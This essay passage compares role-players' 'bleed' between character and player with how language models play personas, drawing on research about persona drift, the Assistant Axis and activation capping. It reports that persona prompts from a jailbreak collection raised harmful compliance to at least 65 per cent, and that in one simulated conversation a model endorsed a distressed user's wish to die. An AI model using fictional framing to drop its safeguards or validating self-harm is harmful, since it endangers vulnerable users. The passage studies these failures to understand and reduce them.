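Evidence for lasting change is much weaker than evidence for learning. *Educational Larp in the Middle School Classroom* (Bowman and Standiford, 2015) followed 23 pupils in Los Angeles through a semester of science larps. In questionnaires given before and after, their interest in science rose, but their scores for teamwork and leadership did not change significantly. In interviews, however, the pupils strongly believed that larp had improved both. The study was too small to rule out an improvement and had no comparison group. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution about any study that relies on asking players whether a game has changed them.

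*Tabletop games like D&D act as "drama therapy in the wild"* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 149 gamers by a team led by the anthropologist Jeffrey Snodgrass. People who felt blended with their character, or saw the character as a separate person, reported greater recent improvements in self-esteem, belonging and similar qualities than people who treated the character as an object. Only 31 per cent of the survey respondents mainly played tabletop games. The team also interviewed 54 role-players, some of whom had given a character traits they disliked in themselves and had become more forgiving of those traits. The survey can't show that the bond with the character caused the improvements, because people whose lives are going well may bond with their characters more easily.

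Luka Brave's 2026 study of resilience in the International Journal of Role-Playing analysed what 109 participants wrote or said about role-playing and coping. One theme was "dramatic rehearsal", or trying out a response to trouble in a game first. The study shows how players think role-playing helps them, but not whether they cope better than people with other group hobbies, such as singing in a choir.

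An experiment from outside the hobby comes closer to showing a lasting effect. In 1965 the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann asked 14 young women who smoked to play a patient whose doctor tells her that she has lung cancer. Another 12 listened to a recording of such a session. Two weeks later, the women who had played the patient said they were smoking about ten fewer cigarettes a day, and the listeners about five fewer. A difference remained after eighteen months. Both groups had heard the same facts, so acting the scene apparently added to the effect, although the groups were tiny and the women reported their own smoking. However, the women still had good reasons to smoke less after the role-play ended, so this looks more like vivid learning than bleed.

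### Playing someone else's hardship

Elias plays a freer version of himself. Other larps cast comfortable people as refugees, prisoners or the poor, in the hope that they will become more empathetic. Diana Leonard, Jovo Janjetovic and Maximilian Usman call this "dark tourism". According to *Issue 11* of the International Journal of Role-Playing, which published their article, they think it can help players take another person's perspective but can do harm if done carelessly. The editors add that players' own privilege affects how they portray marginalised people.

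One danger is that players overestimate how well they understand the people they portray. A player who waits barefoot for an official in *The Asylum Seekers Larp* learns what it is like to be nervous for an afternoon, but not what it is like to wait two years with a brother in prison back home, and she may not notice the difference. In 25 experiments reported in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley found that imagining another person's perspective generally didn't help people judge that person's thoughts and feelings more accurately, and sometimes made them more confident. Asking the other person did make their judgments more accurate.

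Acting out a hardship can even teach the wrong lesson. In experiments that Arielle Silverman and colleagues published in 2015, people who had moved around blindfolded judged blind people less capable of working and living independently. They assumed that all of life with blindness was like the first few minutes. The player who portrayed the official and became sure that all the asylum seekers were lying may have made a similar mistake by treating her experience in a game as knowledge about real applicants.

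Defenders of these larps can reply that players may leave curious about a hardship instead of certain that they understand it. Many of Montola's interviewees, for example, were wary of claiming to understand rape. If players could only portray hardships they had suffered, larps about asylum would need real asylum seekers to relive their interviews, or else have no applicant characters. Leonard and colleagues therefore recommend ways to portray such characters respectfully instead of arguing for a ban.

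The reply is convincing for larps that teach players how a system works. A player whose official has three places for twelve applicants can learn that a quota forces officials to turn away people they believe. The reply is much weaker when organisers promise to show players what it feels like to be a refugee. Organisers could test that promise by asking players afterwards to guess what former asylum seekers found hardest and say how sure they are, then inviting some former asylum seekers to give the answers.

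### When the teacher writes the world

The teachers who run Peace in Our Time decide what happens when a nation closes its borders. If every nation that does so is bankrupt by Thursday, Freja will conclude that closed borders are ruinous and feel that she discovered this herself. The claim would be easier for her to question if a textbook stated it outright.

Some designers see bleed as an opportunity to teach or change players. The 2026 editorial in the *International Journal of Role-Playing* describes a study of how a critical political message can be "smuggled" into a commercial *Dungeons & Dragons* adventure. A designer with the opposite politics could use the same method.

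Teachers influence beliefs in ordinary lessons too, and anyone who simulates a migrant crisis has to decide what causes what. The fair remedy is to show pupils those decisions. On Friday afternoon the teachers can put the rules on the board, explain why closing a border cost so much, and ask what would have happened if it had cost less. *Europe 2045* adds another safeguard by giving students opposing projects to argue for, so they hear the best case for several of them in a day.

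Consent is harder to arrange in a school. Adults chose to attend *Epiphany* and supplied their own beliefs for it, whereas a pupil can't leave a compulsory lesson. Even among the paid volunteers on the spaceship, one in five disliked the method. Pupils shouldn't have to share private memories to pass history, so a teacher can offer those who dislike the method the same material in another form, such as by letting them report on the summit for a newspaper.

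### Bad habits and old panics

If Bowman can take on a healer character's faith, another player can presumably take on a tyrant's contempt. The 2026 editorial accepts that role-playing games may reinforce damaging social norms as well as challenge them. It uses the philosopher John Dewey's word "miseducation" for experiences that teach something but narrow people's later growth. For example, Sarah Albom analyzed the *Dungeons & Dragons* rulebook and found that it encourages violent solutions much more than peaceful ones.

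One reply is that players usually don't want to become tyrants. Ida chose her goal, practised for it and made a promise about Thursday. The woman who plays a tyrant does none of this, and she may leave the larp more alert to bullying than before. This reply works well for opinions and ambitions, but it is less reassuring about habits such as Ida's new posture, which she picked up the first time without wanting or noticing it.

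Many role-players dislike discussing whether games can change players, for reasons that go back to the 1980s. During the "Satanic Panic", American campaigners claimed that *Dungeons & Dragons* led teenagers into devil worship and suicide, and that players would lose touch with reality. Players spent years answering that it was only a game. Someone who remembers this may well be suspicious when a designer says that a weekend of role-play can transform a person, because the campaigners made a similar claim.

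That suspicion is useful if people apply it evenly. The campaigners relied on striking individual stories, as do many claims for transformative larp. A school that wants to know whether a year of games has made Freja more confident should compare her with similar pupils elsewhere and look for harm as carefully as for benefits. Because Østerskov is a boarding school, it could start by asking her roommates whether she has become more confident or just more domineering.

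## Does a role-play frame protect a language model's assistant identity?

Language models also play characters, and researchers have begun to study how a role affects the model. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns this from an enormous quantity of human writing, including novels, manuals and forum posts, so it can continue many kinds of text, from a pirate's speech to a tax guide. Its developers then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant, and this default character is called its assistant identity. A user or a company can ask it to play another character, called a persona, usually by describing that character at the start of the conversation.

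Suppose Anna plans to run her lighthouse game again and asks a language model to play the keeper who drowned his two brothers. For an hour he lies to her sailors and threatens them with a knife. Then Anna types that the game is over and asks the model for help with an email inviting people to play.

### The assistant as player

A larper could describe this conversation by treating the assistant as the player and the keeper as the character.

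| Role-playing term | Counterpart in a language model | In Anna's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Player | The assistant identity | The assistant that would have answered her without the game |
| Character | The requested persona | The keeper |
| Bleed-in | Assistant habits showing in the persona | The keeper puts down his knife and suggests that everyone talk about their feelings |
| Bleed-out | The persona's traits showing in the assistant | The email warns guests what happens to people who arrive late |
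| Alibi | "It is only fiction" | Anna doesn't conclude from the keeper's lies that the assistant lies |

The keeper's threats are no problem in themselves, because Anna asked for a murderer and he is threatening only fictional sailors. It would be a problem if playing him led the model to do something for a real person that the assistant would refuse, such as giving dangerous advice. Whether the keeper's traits remain after Anna ends the game is a separate question. A model could behave well during the role and still keep the traits afterward, or the reverse. Researchers have studied models' conduct during a role much more than whether its traits remain afterward.

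### From ghost to consultant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant identity in the activations of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it writes. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space and look for directions in that space that correspond to particular kinds of behaviour.

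Lu and colleagues gave each model 275 roles, among them editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they used five instructions and asked 240 questions under each one, which produced 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a jester and an editor should answer differently. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that didn't and averaged the activations of the rest to get a position for each role. They located the default assistant in the same way, using answers to the same questions without a role.

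The roles differed most along one direction. Ghosts, bards and leviathans lay towards one end, and reviewers, evaluators and consultants lay towards the other, with the default assistant close to the extreme of that end. The order of the roles was nearly the same in all three models, which come from different companies. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average fully played role to the default assistant.

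To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the question.

A version of Gemma without the assistant training had almost the same main direction. When the researchers pushed models without this training towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as people in helping professions, such as therapists and consultants. The assistant therefore seems to be based substantially on human roles that the models had already learned from text.

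### Drift without a role

Lu and colleagues next had stronger models play users in conversations with the three models, which received no role. They ran 100 conversations, each of up to fifteen turns, on each of four subjects for every pairing. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was programming. They mostly stayed there when helping with writing too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, perhaps because some users wanted a particular literary voice. All three models moved well away from their default in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Users' confessions of distress had this effect, as did demands that a model describe its own experience.

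This movement is persona drift, though other papers, such as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), use the term for nearly the opposite, the fading of an assigned role. The movement isn't bleed, because nobody in these conversations was playing a character. It is more like a crisis line volunteer gradually adopting a caller's view of the world. So avoiding role-play doesn't keep a model in its assistant identity.

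The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where a model's next answer fell on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The first result is mildly encouraging for Anna, because a request for help with an email is the kind of message that goes with assistant-like activity. But users' messages also reflect the conversation so far, so earlier turns may still have had an effect.

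Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis predicted compliance with harmful requests. They opened 2,750 conversations with a role and a harmless question, then continued each one separately with each of 440 harmful requests. The further a model was from the assistant end after its first answer, the more often it complied with the harmful request (the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52). Distance didn't fully predict compliance, since models playing demons complied more than models playing angels at about the same distance. Lu and colleagues describe no step that ended the role before the harmful request, so the experiment covers behavior during a role.

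Fictional framing can weaken a model's refusals. On one set of persona prompts, the three models gave harmful answers at least 65 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 per cent without a persona. This shows that a fictional frame does not by itself stop a persona from changing a model's behaviour. However, the prompts came from a collection meant to defeat safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary games like Anna's.

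### Putting a floor under the assistant

Lu and colleagues tried to hold models in place with activation capping, which sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activations may be. If *h* is the list of activations, *v* the Assistant Axis (with length 1) and *τ* the minimum, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the model is at position 8, the difference is 3, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. At position 3, the difference is −2, so the formula moves the activations 2 units towards the assistant, to 5. The researchers set the minimum at about the assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 processing layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

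On 1,100 persona prompts, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. The AI company Anthropic, which helped to run the research programme, gives a figure of roughly 50 per cent in its own summary. There were so many harmful answers to begin with that either reduction leaves a lot. The capped models did as well as the uncapped ones, and sometimes slightly better, on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues had tried many settings and chose the best partly by these scores, which tends to make results look better than they are.

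They also replayed some long conversations with capping. In one of the originals, a simulated user in distress had become attached to Llama, and Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to die. With capping, Llama's replies identified the danger and encouraged contact with other people.

None of the four ability tests measured acting. In one replay, a capped Qwen still accepted the part of a dishonest broker but refused the shady requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer would want that in this case, but Anna might find a capped keeper no longer frightening. None of the three models was a leading one even when the paper appeared in January 2026, and all the users were simulated.

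### The cautious murderer

Other researchers have looked for signs of the assistant in the characters it plays. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped forty short stories and drama scripts partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At each consequential decision, they also recorded what the same model did with the character's personality and goals removed but the name, location and memories kept.

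In about three-quarters of the 2,824 decisions analysed, the model's default choice was already one the character would accept. The persona demonstrably changed how forceful the action was in fewer than one in five. When a persona called for crossing a line, such as by theft or threats, the character did something milder a fifth of the time. Such softening was rare when milder personas called for waiting or pressing on. One character, Isolde, placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She stated this perfectly in every interview but backed down when the time came to use force, as did the model without her persona.

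This looks like bleed-in, and it recalls the barbarian Timmus, who turned out gentler than his player had planned. It also affected whole plots. The human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but in the replays the characters mostly waited, and only 7 of the 240 ended with anyone achieving a goal. A single other model narrated every replay and may have contributed to this, but it can't explain the differences at individual decisions, where only the persona changed. The caution had limits, since characters whose personas called for crossing a line still crossed it four times in five.

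Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found traces of the assistant in the internal activity of a small Gemma model during role-play. They broke this activity down into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea or habit. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of the answers from each of the five. Such assistant features were almost absent when the model wrote a story about a character.

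Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps an assistant core that a story character lacks. If so, the assistant is something like a player who remains present while playing a character. But the personas were answering an upset user, while the story characters had no user to answer, so part of the difference may come from the situation. The personas were also described very briefly. An instruction as short as "You are Poppy" leaves much more room for the assistant's own identity than several pages about a murderous lighthouse keeper.

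Playing a role also seems to change what a model says more than what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), two models played historical figures such as Darwin. The researchers trained detectors to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then applied them to claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. Telling a model to play the figure readily changed its answers but barely changed the detectors' scores, although the character's own errors scored higher than other falsehoods. This is close to the weaker form of cognitive quarantine, in which players know that the fiction isn't true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may be responding to something other than truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds.

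### A hundred rounds later

Language models tend to drift out of character during long conversations, whereas a player who spends a whole weekend as a character may become more absorbed in it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually played the characters less faithfully, and their measured personality traits moved towards those they showed without a persona. This happened more when users wanted help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. The models in character at first complied with more unsafe requests than usual, but they refused more as the conversations went on and approached their normal rate.

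A long game doesn't necessarily move a model further from its assistant identity. In these tests, the model returned to that identity as the game went on, and the riskiest part was the beginning. But the users asked prepared questions, and a user who spent 100 rounds drawing the keeper into ever darker scenes might get a different result.

Asking a model about its character is a poor way to detect the fading. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) followed personas through 18-turn conversations and found that the models' descriptions of themselves stayed the same, while outside ratings of how strongly they expressed the persona tended to fall. Isolde's flawless interviews also suggest that asking is unreliable, and human players' self-reports have a similar weakness.

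### When the role ends

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) came closest to testing what happens after a role ends, because of a software fault. "Paul" was a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software told the model to be Paul only at the start of each session, though it kept the whole conversation. One day the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else.

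In the experiments that followed, agents that received the instruction on every turn never failed. When agents received it only once and then handled at least one automatic status check, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, usually with the agent denying that it was Paul. When a friendly conversation with a person replaced the status check, none of 20 agents denied being Paul. Fraile Navarro also tested 18 agents that seemed to have recovered by asking them who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the instruction.

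A model can therefore stop identifying as a persona even after writing a great deal of text in character. This counts against the idea that a model gets stuck in a character. But Fraile Navarro tested one model and measured only which identity it claimed, so an agent that called itself Claude might still have had Paul's sense of humour. Paul was also a helpful agent with no vices, so the test couldn't show whether a model keeps a persona's vices.

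Two other papers give weak evidence that traits can outlast the instruction that produced them. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), models that switched personality mid-conversation usually adopted the new one, but more weakly than if they had started with it. On one questionnaire, a model told to show little openness scored 1.0 from a fresh start and 2.3 after first playing a very open personality. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent became keener to act after receiving an edited description of itself. About two-thirds of the change in behaviour remained after the researchers restored the original. The first experiment replaced one role with another instead of returning to the assistant, and the second didn't involve role-play, so we can't infer from either what Anna's email would be like.

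Researchers could easily test this directly by having a model play the murderous keeper in some conversations and a kindly one in others, for the same number of turns, and ending every game with the same clear message. They would then ask the model to write an email and make a few requests that it should refuse. If judges who hadn't seen the games found the emails colder after the murderer, or if the model refused less often, the murderer's traits would have persisted after the game. In a third set of conversations, the model would only read a transcript of the murderer's scenes. If that had the same effect, it would suggest that playing the character adds nothing beyond reading about him.

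Changes outlast the conversation only if the model stores memories or undergoes further training. Assistants can absorb traits from characters in stories through such training, as in *Story Imprinting* (2026).

### Where the comparison breaks down

Petra's pulse is still racing after Sir Odo's fight, and by Monday she is short of sleep. A character's feelings can last in her body after she has stopped pretending. A language model has no such body, and nothing in it corresponds to Ida's new posture. The fact that players get post-larp blues is also no reason to expect a model to get them.

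Players also go home, where other people call them by their own names and expect ordinary things from them. Anna's model goes straight from the scene with the knife to the email. All the keeper's words are still in the text the model uses to predict its next sentence, whereas Petra has forgotten most of what Sir Odo said and may be sad anyway. If the email is gloomy, the model may just be matching the style of the earlier text, as it would after an hour of discussing funerals. Unless the service saves memories, a new conversation normally removes the keeper more completely than a player can leave a weekend's game behind.

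In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that a language model carries more than the words from one moment of a conversation to the next. It keeps the results of its earlier internal processing and draws on them for each new word, through tens of thousands of links even in a fairly small model. This makes it more plausible that a role could leave some internal trace. But the same model could recompute those results from the same text, so they aren't a private memory that would survive if Anna deleted the conversation.

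The most serious difficulty is that the assistant may also be a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as something like a character in a story that the model generates, selected and refined by further training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a related argument that developers never fully specified this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. On these views, when Anna asks for the keeper, the model may be switching from one character to another, with no player underneath. "Bleed-out" would also mean something different depending on whether the individual is the model running in one conversation or is tied to a persona, and Beckmann and Butlin take both ideas seriously.

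The assistant identity resembles a player's in one important way, which is that models tend to return to it when a role loses its support. But it is less stable than a player's own identity. An hour of questions about what consciousness feels like may draw a model away from the assistant identity, while a player like Petra would still be herself afterward.

Alibi applies least well to language models. A larper uses a foam sword because the fight is fictional, and it won't wound Oskar as a real one would. A model acts by writing, and accurate dangerous advice works equally well whether the assistant or a fictional poisoner gives it. Anna can still excuse the keeper's lies, and the experiments with Darwin give her some reason to, but knowing that the poisoner is fictional doesn't protect a person who follows his advice.

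The conclusions about conduct hold whether or not there is a player inside the model. A role-play frame doesn't reliably protect the assistant's limits while the role lasts, although many of the assistant's habits persist. In the long conversations tested so far, models moved back towards their defaults, so longer play doesn't necessarily mean more bleed. We don't yet know whether a dark character leaves traits behind after a clear ending, so for now Anna should read the email before she sends it.

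## Would players' techniques for managing bleed work for language models?

Anna checks the model after the game by reading the email. Role-players also have techniques for use before and during a game, and most of them have an obvious counterpart in a chat window. There, a technique can protect the person typing or keep the model's conduct steady. In a larp, the same pause may help both Oskar and Marta, since either of them may be in trouble. With a model, the person's distress and the model's misconduct can occur separately. Anna could be enjoying herself while the keeper gives her working instructions for a poison, and a model could stay polite and helpful while the person typing is in tears.

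### Limits agreed beforehand

Players agree on limits before a game because it is hard to object in the middle of one. Anna can do the same by typing that the keeper must never harm a child. The company that makes the model also sets limits, which Anna has no say in. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its intended rules in the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. Below them come rules that only OpenAI can adjust, then instructions from developers (the companies that build products on the model), then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For instance, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

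Under these rules the model should play the keeper for as long as Anna wants, and he can be as foul-mouthed as the story requires. But root rules still apply, even though he is fictional. The model's own earlier messages carry no authority, so if the keeper promises in the third scene to answer any question his guest asks, that promise doesn't bind the assistant.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the ranking essentially unchanged. One root rule he quotes requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when someone describes the task as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This is close to the opposite of alibi. A model playing a blackmailer with access to Anna's email account shouldn't annoy her real contacts because the story calls for threatening letters. Mowshowitz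 finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, and he has a point, since the letters themselves would be just as real.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Tabletop players similarly disagree about whether to use consent checklists or simply pay attention to their friends. It is easier to check whether a model has kept a rule than whether it has used good judgement, but good judgement copes better with things nobody thought to list, such as the breathing behind Anna's locked door.

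All of this describes what developers want. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. Role-play may widen the gap. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a trade-off between staying faithful to a persona and following instructions, and Anna's limit is an instruction. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the software also cuts part of the history, and the user may not notice. It prioritises recent and relevant text, but a limit set in the first minute could still be lost.

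The obvious remedy is for the software to repeat the limits throughout. When Zhang and colleagues gave models an explicit description of a character, the character stayed stable for the whole story, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits, whereas characters without a description drifted. Repeating limits may help in the same way, but the experiment didn't test prohibitions. A model may also recite a limit and still break it, just as Isolde described her ruthlessness perfectly and then backed down.

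### A line from the cellar

Suppose Nadia is at home late one night, playing the lighthouse story with a model. After two hours the keeper has locked her sailor in the flooded cellar, and she types, "Leave me down here. Nobody would notice anyway." Like Tom's complaint at the foot of the castle wall, the line makes sense both inside and outside the fiction. It suits the sailor, but Nadia's father died a few months ago, and she might also be talking about herself. The model can't look at her face, as Anna could, and has only her words to go on.

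If the model stays in character, the keeper's most natural reply is to agree that nobody will notice. That gives Nadia the kind of villain she came for if she was speaking as the sailor, but if she was speaking for herself, the model that has kept her company all evening has told her that nobody would miss her.

The model could steer instead. It narrates the world as well as playing the keeper, so it has more ways to steer than Petra had. It could have the sailor's shipmates come along the rocks with lanterns, calling her name. That would be kind in either case, and Nadia wouldn't have to explain anything. But if she needs help, she still hasn't received any. If she replies that the shipmates soon gave up and went home, the model knows little more than before about whether she needs it. And if she wanted a bleak story, the model has changed it without telling her why.

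The model can pause briefly in two sentences, using its ordinary voice to say that it is stepping out of the story for a moment, ask whether the sailor or Nadia herself was speaking, and add that either answer is fine. If it was the sailor, Nadia loses a few seconds and some of the mood, but if she was speaking for herself, she can now say so to the model instead of to a character who is threatening her with a knife.

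For a line this ambiguous, the pause is the best of the three. Suppose one such line in fifty is meant in earnest. A model that always asks will interrupt forty-nine stories unnecessarily, which is irritating but much less harmful than one cruel reply to somebody who meant it. Asking does more harm if the model does it after every gloomy sentence, because users will start to answer without thinking or will move to a service that never asks. When the sailor shouts that the water has reached her knees, the model doesn't need to ask and can have the keeper laugh at her.

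The model should do more than pause if Nadia mentions her own flat or a plan to hurt herself. It should drop the story, ask whether she is safe, and help her reach a crisis line, the emergency services or somebody she trusts. It shouldn't offer to go back to the cellar afterwards. Even if she says it was only the sailor, the shipmates with their lanterns would be a sensible next scene, since people who are overwhelmed often say they are fine.

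OpenAI's published aims fit this approach fairly well. As Mowshowitz summarises the new Spec, models should ask for clarification when needed and shouldn't treat a guess about what a user would decide as the user's actual decision. Whether a model carries on as the keeper or abandons the story at the first dark line, it is guessing whether Nadia is fine. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec's guidance on distress has said since October 2025 that models should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing harmful ideas, which rules out the keeper's reply if Nadia meant what she wrote. With users aged 13 to 17, the story shouldn't get as far as the cellar, because OpenAI wants its models to refuse violent immersive role-play with them.

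### Who notices that something is wrong?

Nadia could agree on a stop word with the model before they begin. Some of the reasons larpers don't call "cut" wouldn't apply to her. No other players would turn to look at her, she wouldn't owe the model a grand finale, and she could close the window whenever she liked. But to use the word, she would still have to notice that the story was hurting her, and somebody absorbed in a story may notice late or not at all. She also has less help than Oskar had in his cellar, where Petra stood at the door and could have stopped the scene for him.

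Larpers use check-ins because people in distress may not speak up until somebody asks. A model would do better to ask Nadia how she is when the story turns towards something like death or abandonment than to ask every half hour, since she would soon answer a routine question with "fine" out of habit. It would also do well to offer "not sure" as an answer, which larpers signal with a flat hand.

A signal that depends on the model to detect trouble has a similar weakness. In Lu and colleagues' tests, users' distress was one of the things that drew models away from the assistant identity, so the model may be least dependable when Nadia needs it to step out of the story.

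A pause probably brings the model out of character, but only briefly. Its answers tend to follow the user's latest message, so if Nadia replies in plain words about her evening, the next answer should be fairly assistant-like. Her next line from the cellar should then bring the keeper back. This is only a reasonable guess, since the tests didn't involve role-play.

A check-in can also change how a model plays a character. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, most agents with a single early instruction stopped answering as Paul after an automatic status check, the closest equivalent to a check-in. In Anna's case, this would only mean losing a good villain. It would matter more if the character's instructions also contained its safety limits, as they might in a commercial companion app.

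It is safer to give the job to something outside the scene. Activation capping does this for the model's conduct, but it doesn't check how Nadia is. In 2025, OpenAI described a "router" that sent parts of conversations showing acute distress to a different model. This doesn't require Nadia or the model playing the keeper to signal a problem. But the router has to recognise distress, and it could miss Nadia's because her line looks like dialogue. If the second model receives the whole story, it may also pick up the keeper's manner, since the models that Zhang and colleagues left without a character description at first worked out the character from the scenes already played.

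There is some evidence that training improves replies to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update that drew on advice from more than 170 mental health experts cut the number of replies falling short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the percentage doesn't show how many poor replies remained. The figure also covers sensitive conversations in general, and an open confession is easier to recognise than a line that could belong to a frightened sailor in a story. A better test for role-play would use lines from real stories whose writers had later explained, with their consent, whether they were speaking for themselves. Researchers could then count how often a model paused at the lines where they were.

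### Two ways to end a role

A larper de-roles by taking off the sword belt and using her own name again. To de-role a language model, Anna can write, "The game is over. Please answer as yourself," which instructs it to resume the assistant identity but leaves everything the keeper said in its context. She can also open a new conversation, which removes that text.

Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority, so Anna's message should end a role that she assigned. If a developer assigned the role, her message has less authority and may not end it. Her message also needs to be clear, because when a model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. If Anna types only "Now write an invitation for Friday", the model may write it as the keeper and still be following the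 rules.

She shouldn't judge the result by its tone alone, because most of Fraile Navarro's agents that seemed to have recovered still didn't identify as Paul. Their case is the reverse of Anna's, since they had lost the persona rather than the assistant, but it still makes a normal-sounding reply weak evidence of recovery. Asking "Who are you?" may not settle it either, because even the agents that kept their instruction typically claimed to be Paul and acknowledged the underlying model in the same answer.

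A new conversation is better for anything important, as long as the service hasn't saved the keeper in its memory. Anna also loses the plot, the guest list and anything else she wanted to keep, but she can paste in a short summary in her own plain prose, without the keeper's speeches.

### Talking about it afterwards

A debrief lets players check that the others are all right and make sense of what happened. Debriefing a model by asking what it was like to be a murderer could draw it away from the assistant identity, as questions about a model's own experience tend to do. Anyone worried about the model's conduct would learn more by having a person or another model read the transcript.

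Fraile Navarro's experiments repeatedly put agents into a state that resembled dissociation. As a precaution for the models' sake, Fraile Navarro gave each affected agent a corrective "frame-break" at the end. This takes almost no effort, and it may be a decent habit while nobody knows whether models have anything like welfare. Using it doesn't show that the agents needed it, or that it would make the next email from an agent playing a villain any safer.

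Nadia may want to talk after a story like this one, and the model can offer to, once it has stopped playing the keeper. But it hasn't had the same evening, so it can't compare notes with her as Marta could with Oskar. Another root rule, which OpenAI added in October 2025, requires its models to support people's ties to the wider world and discourages language that could leave them isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. So the model might ask whether she would like to ring somebody. Anna would be a good choice, since she knows the lighthouse and was there when Nadia tapped the card.
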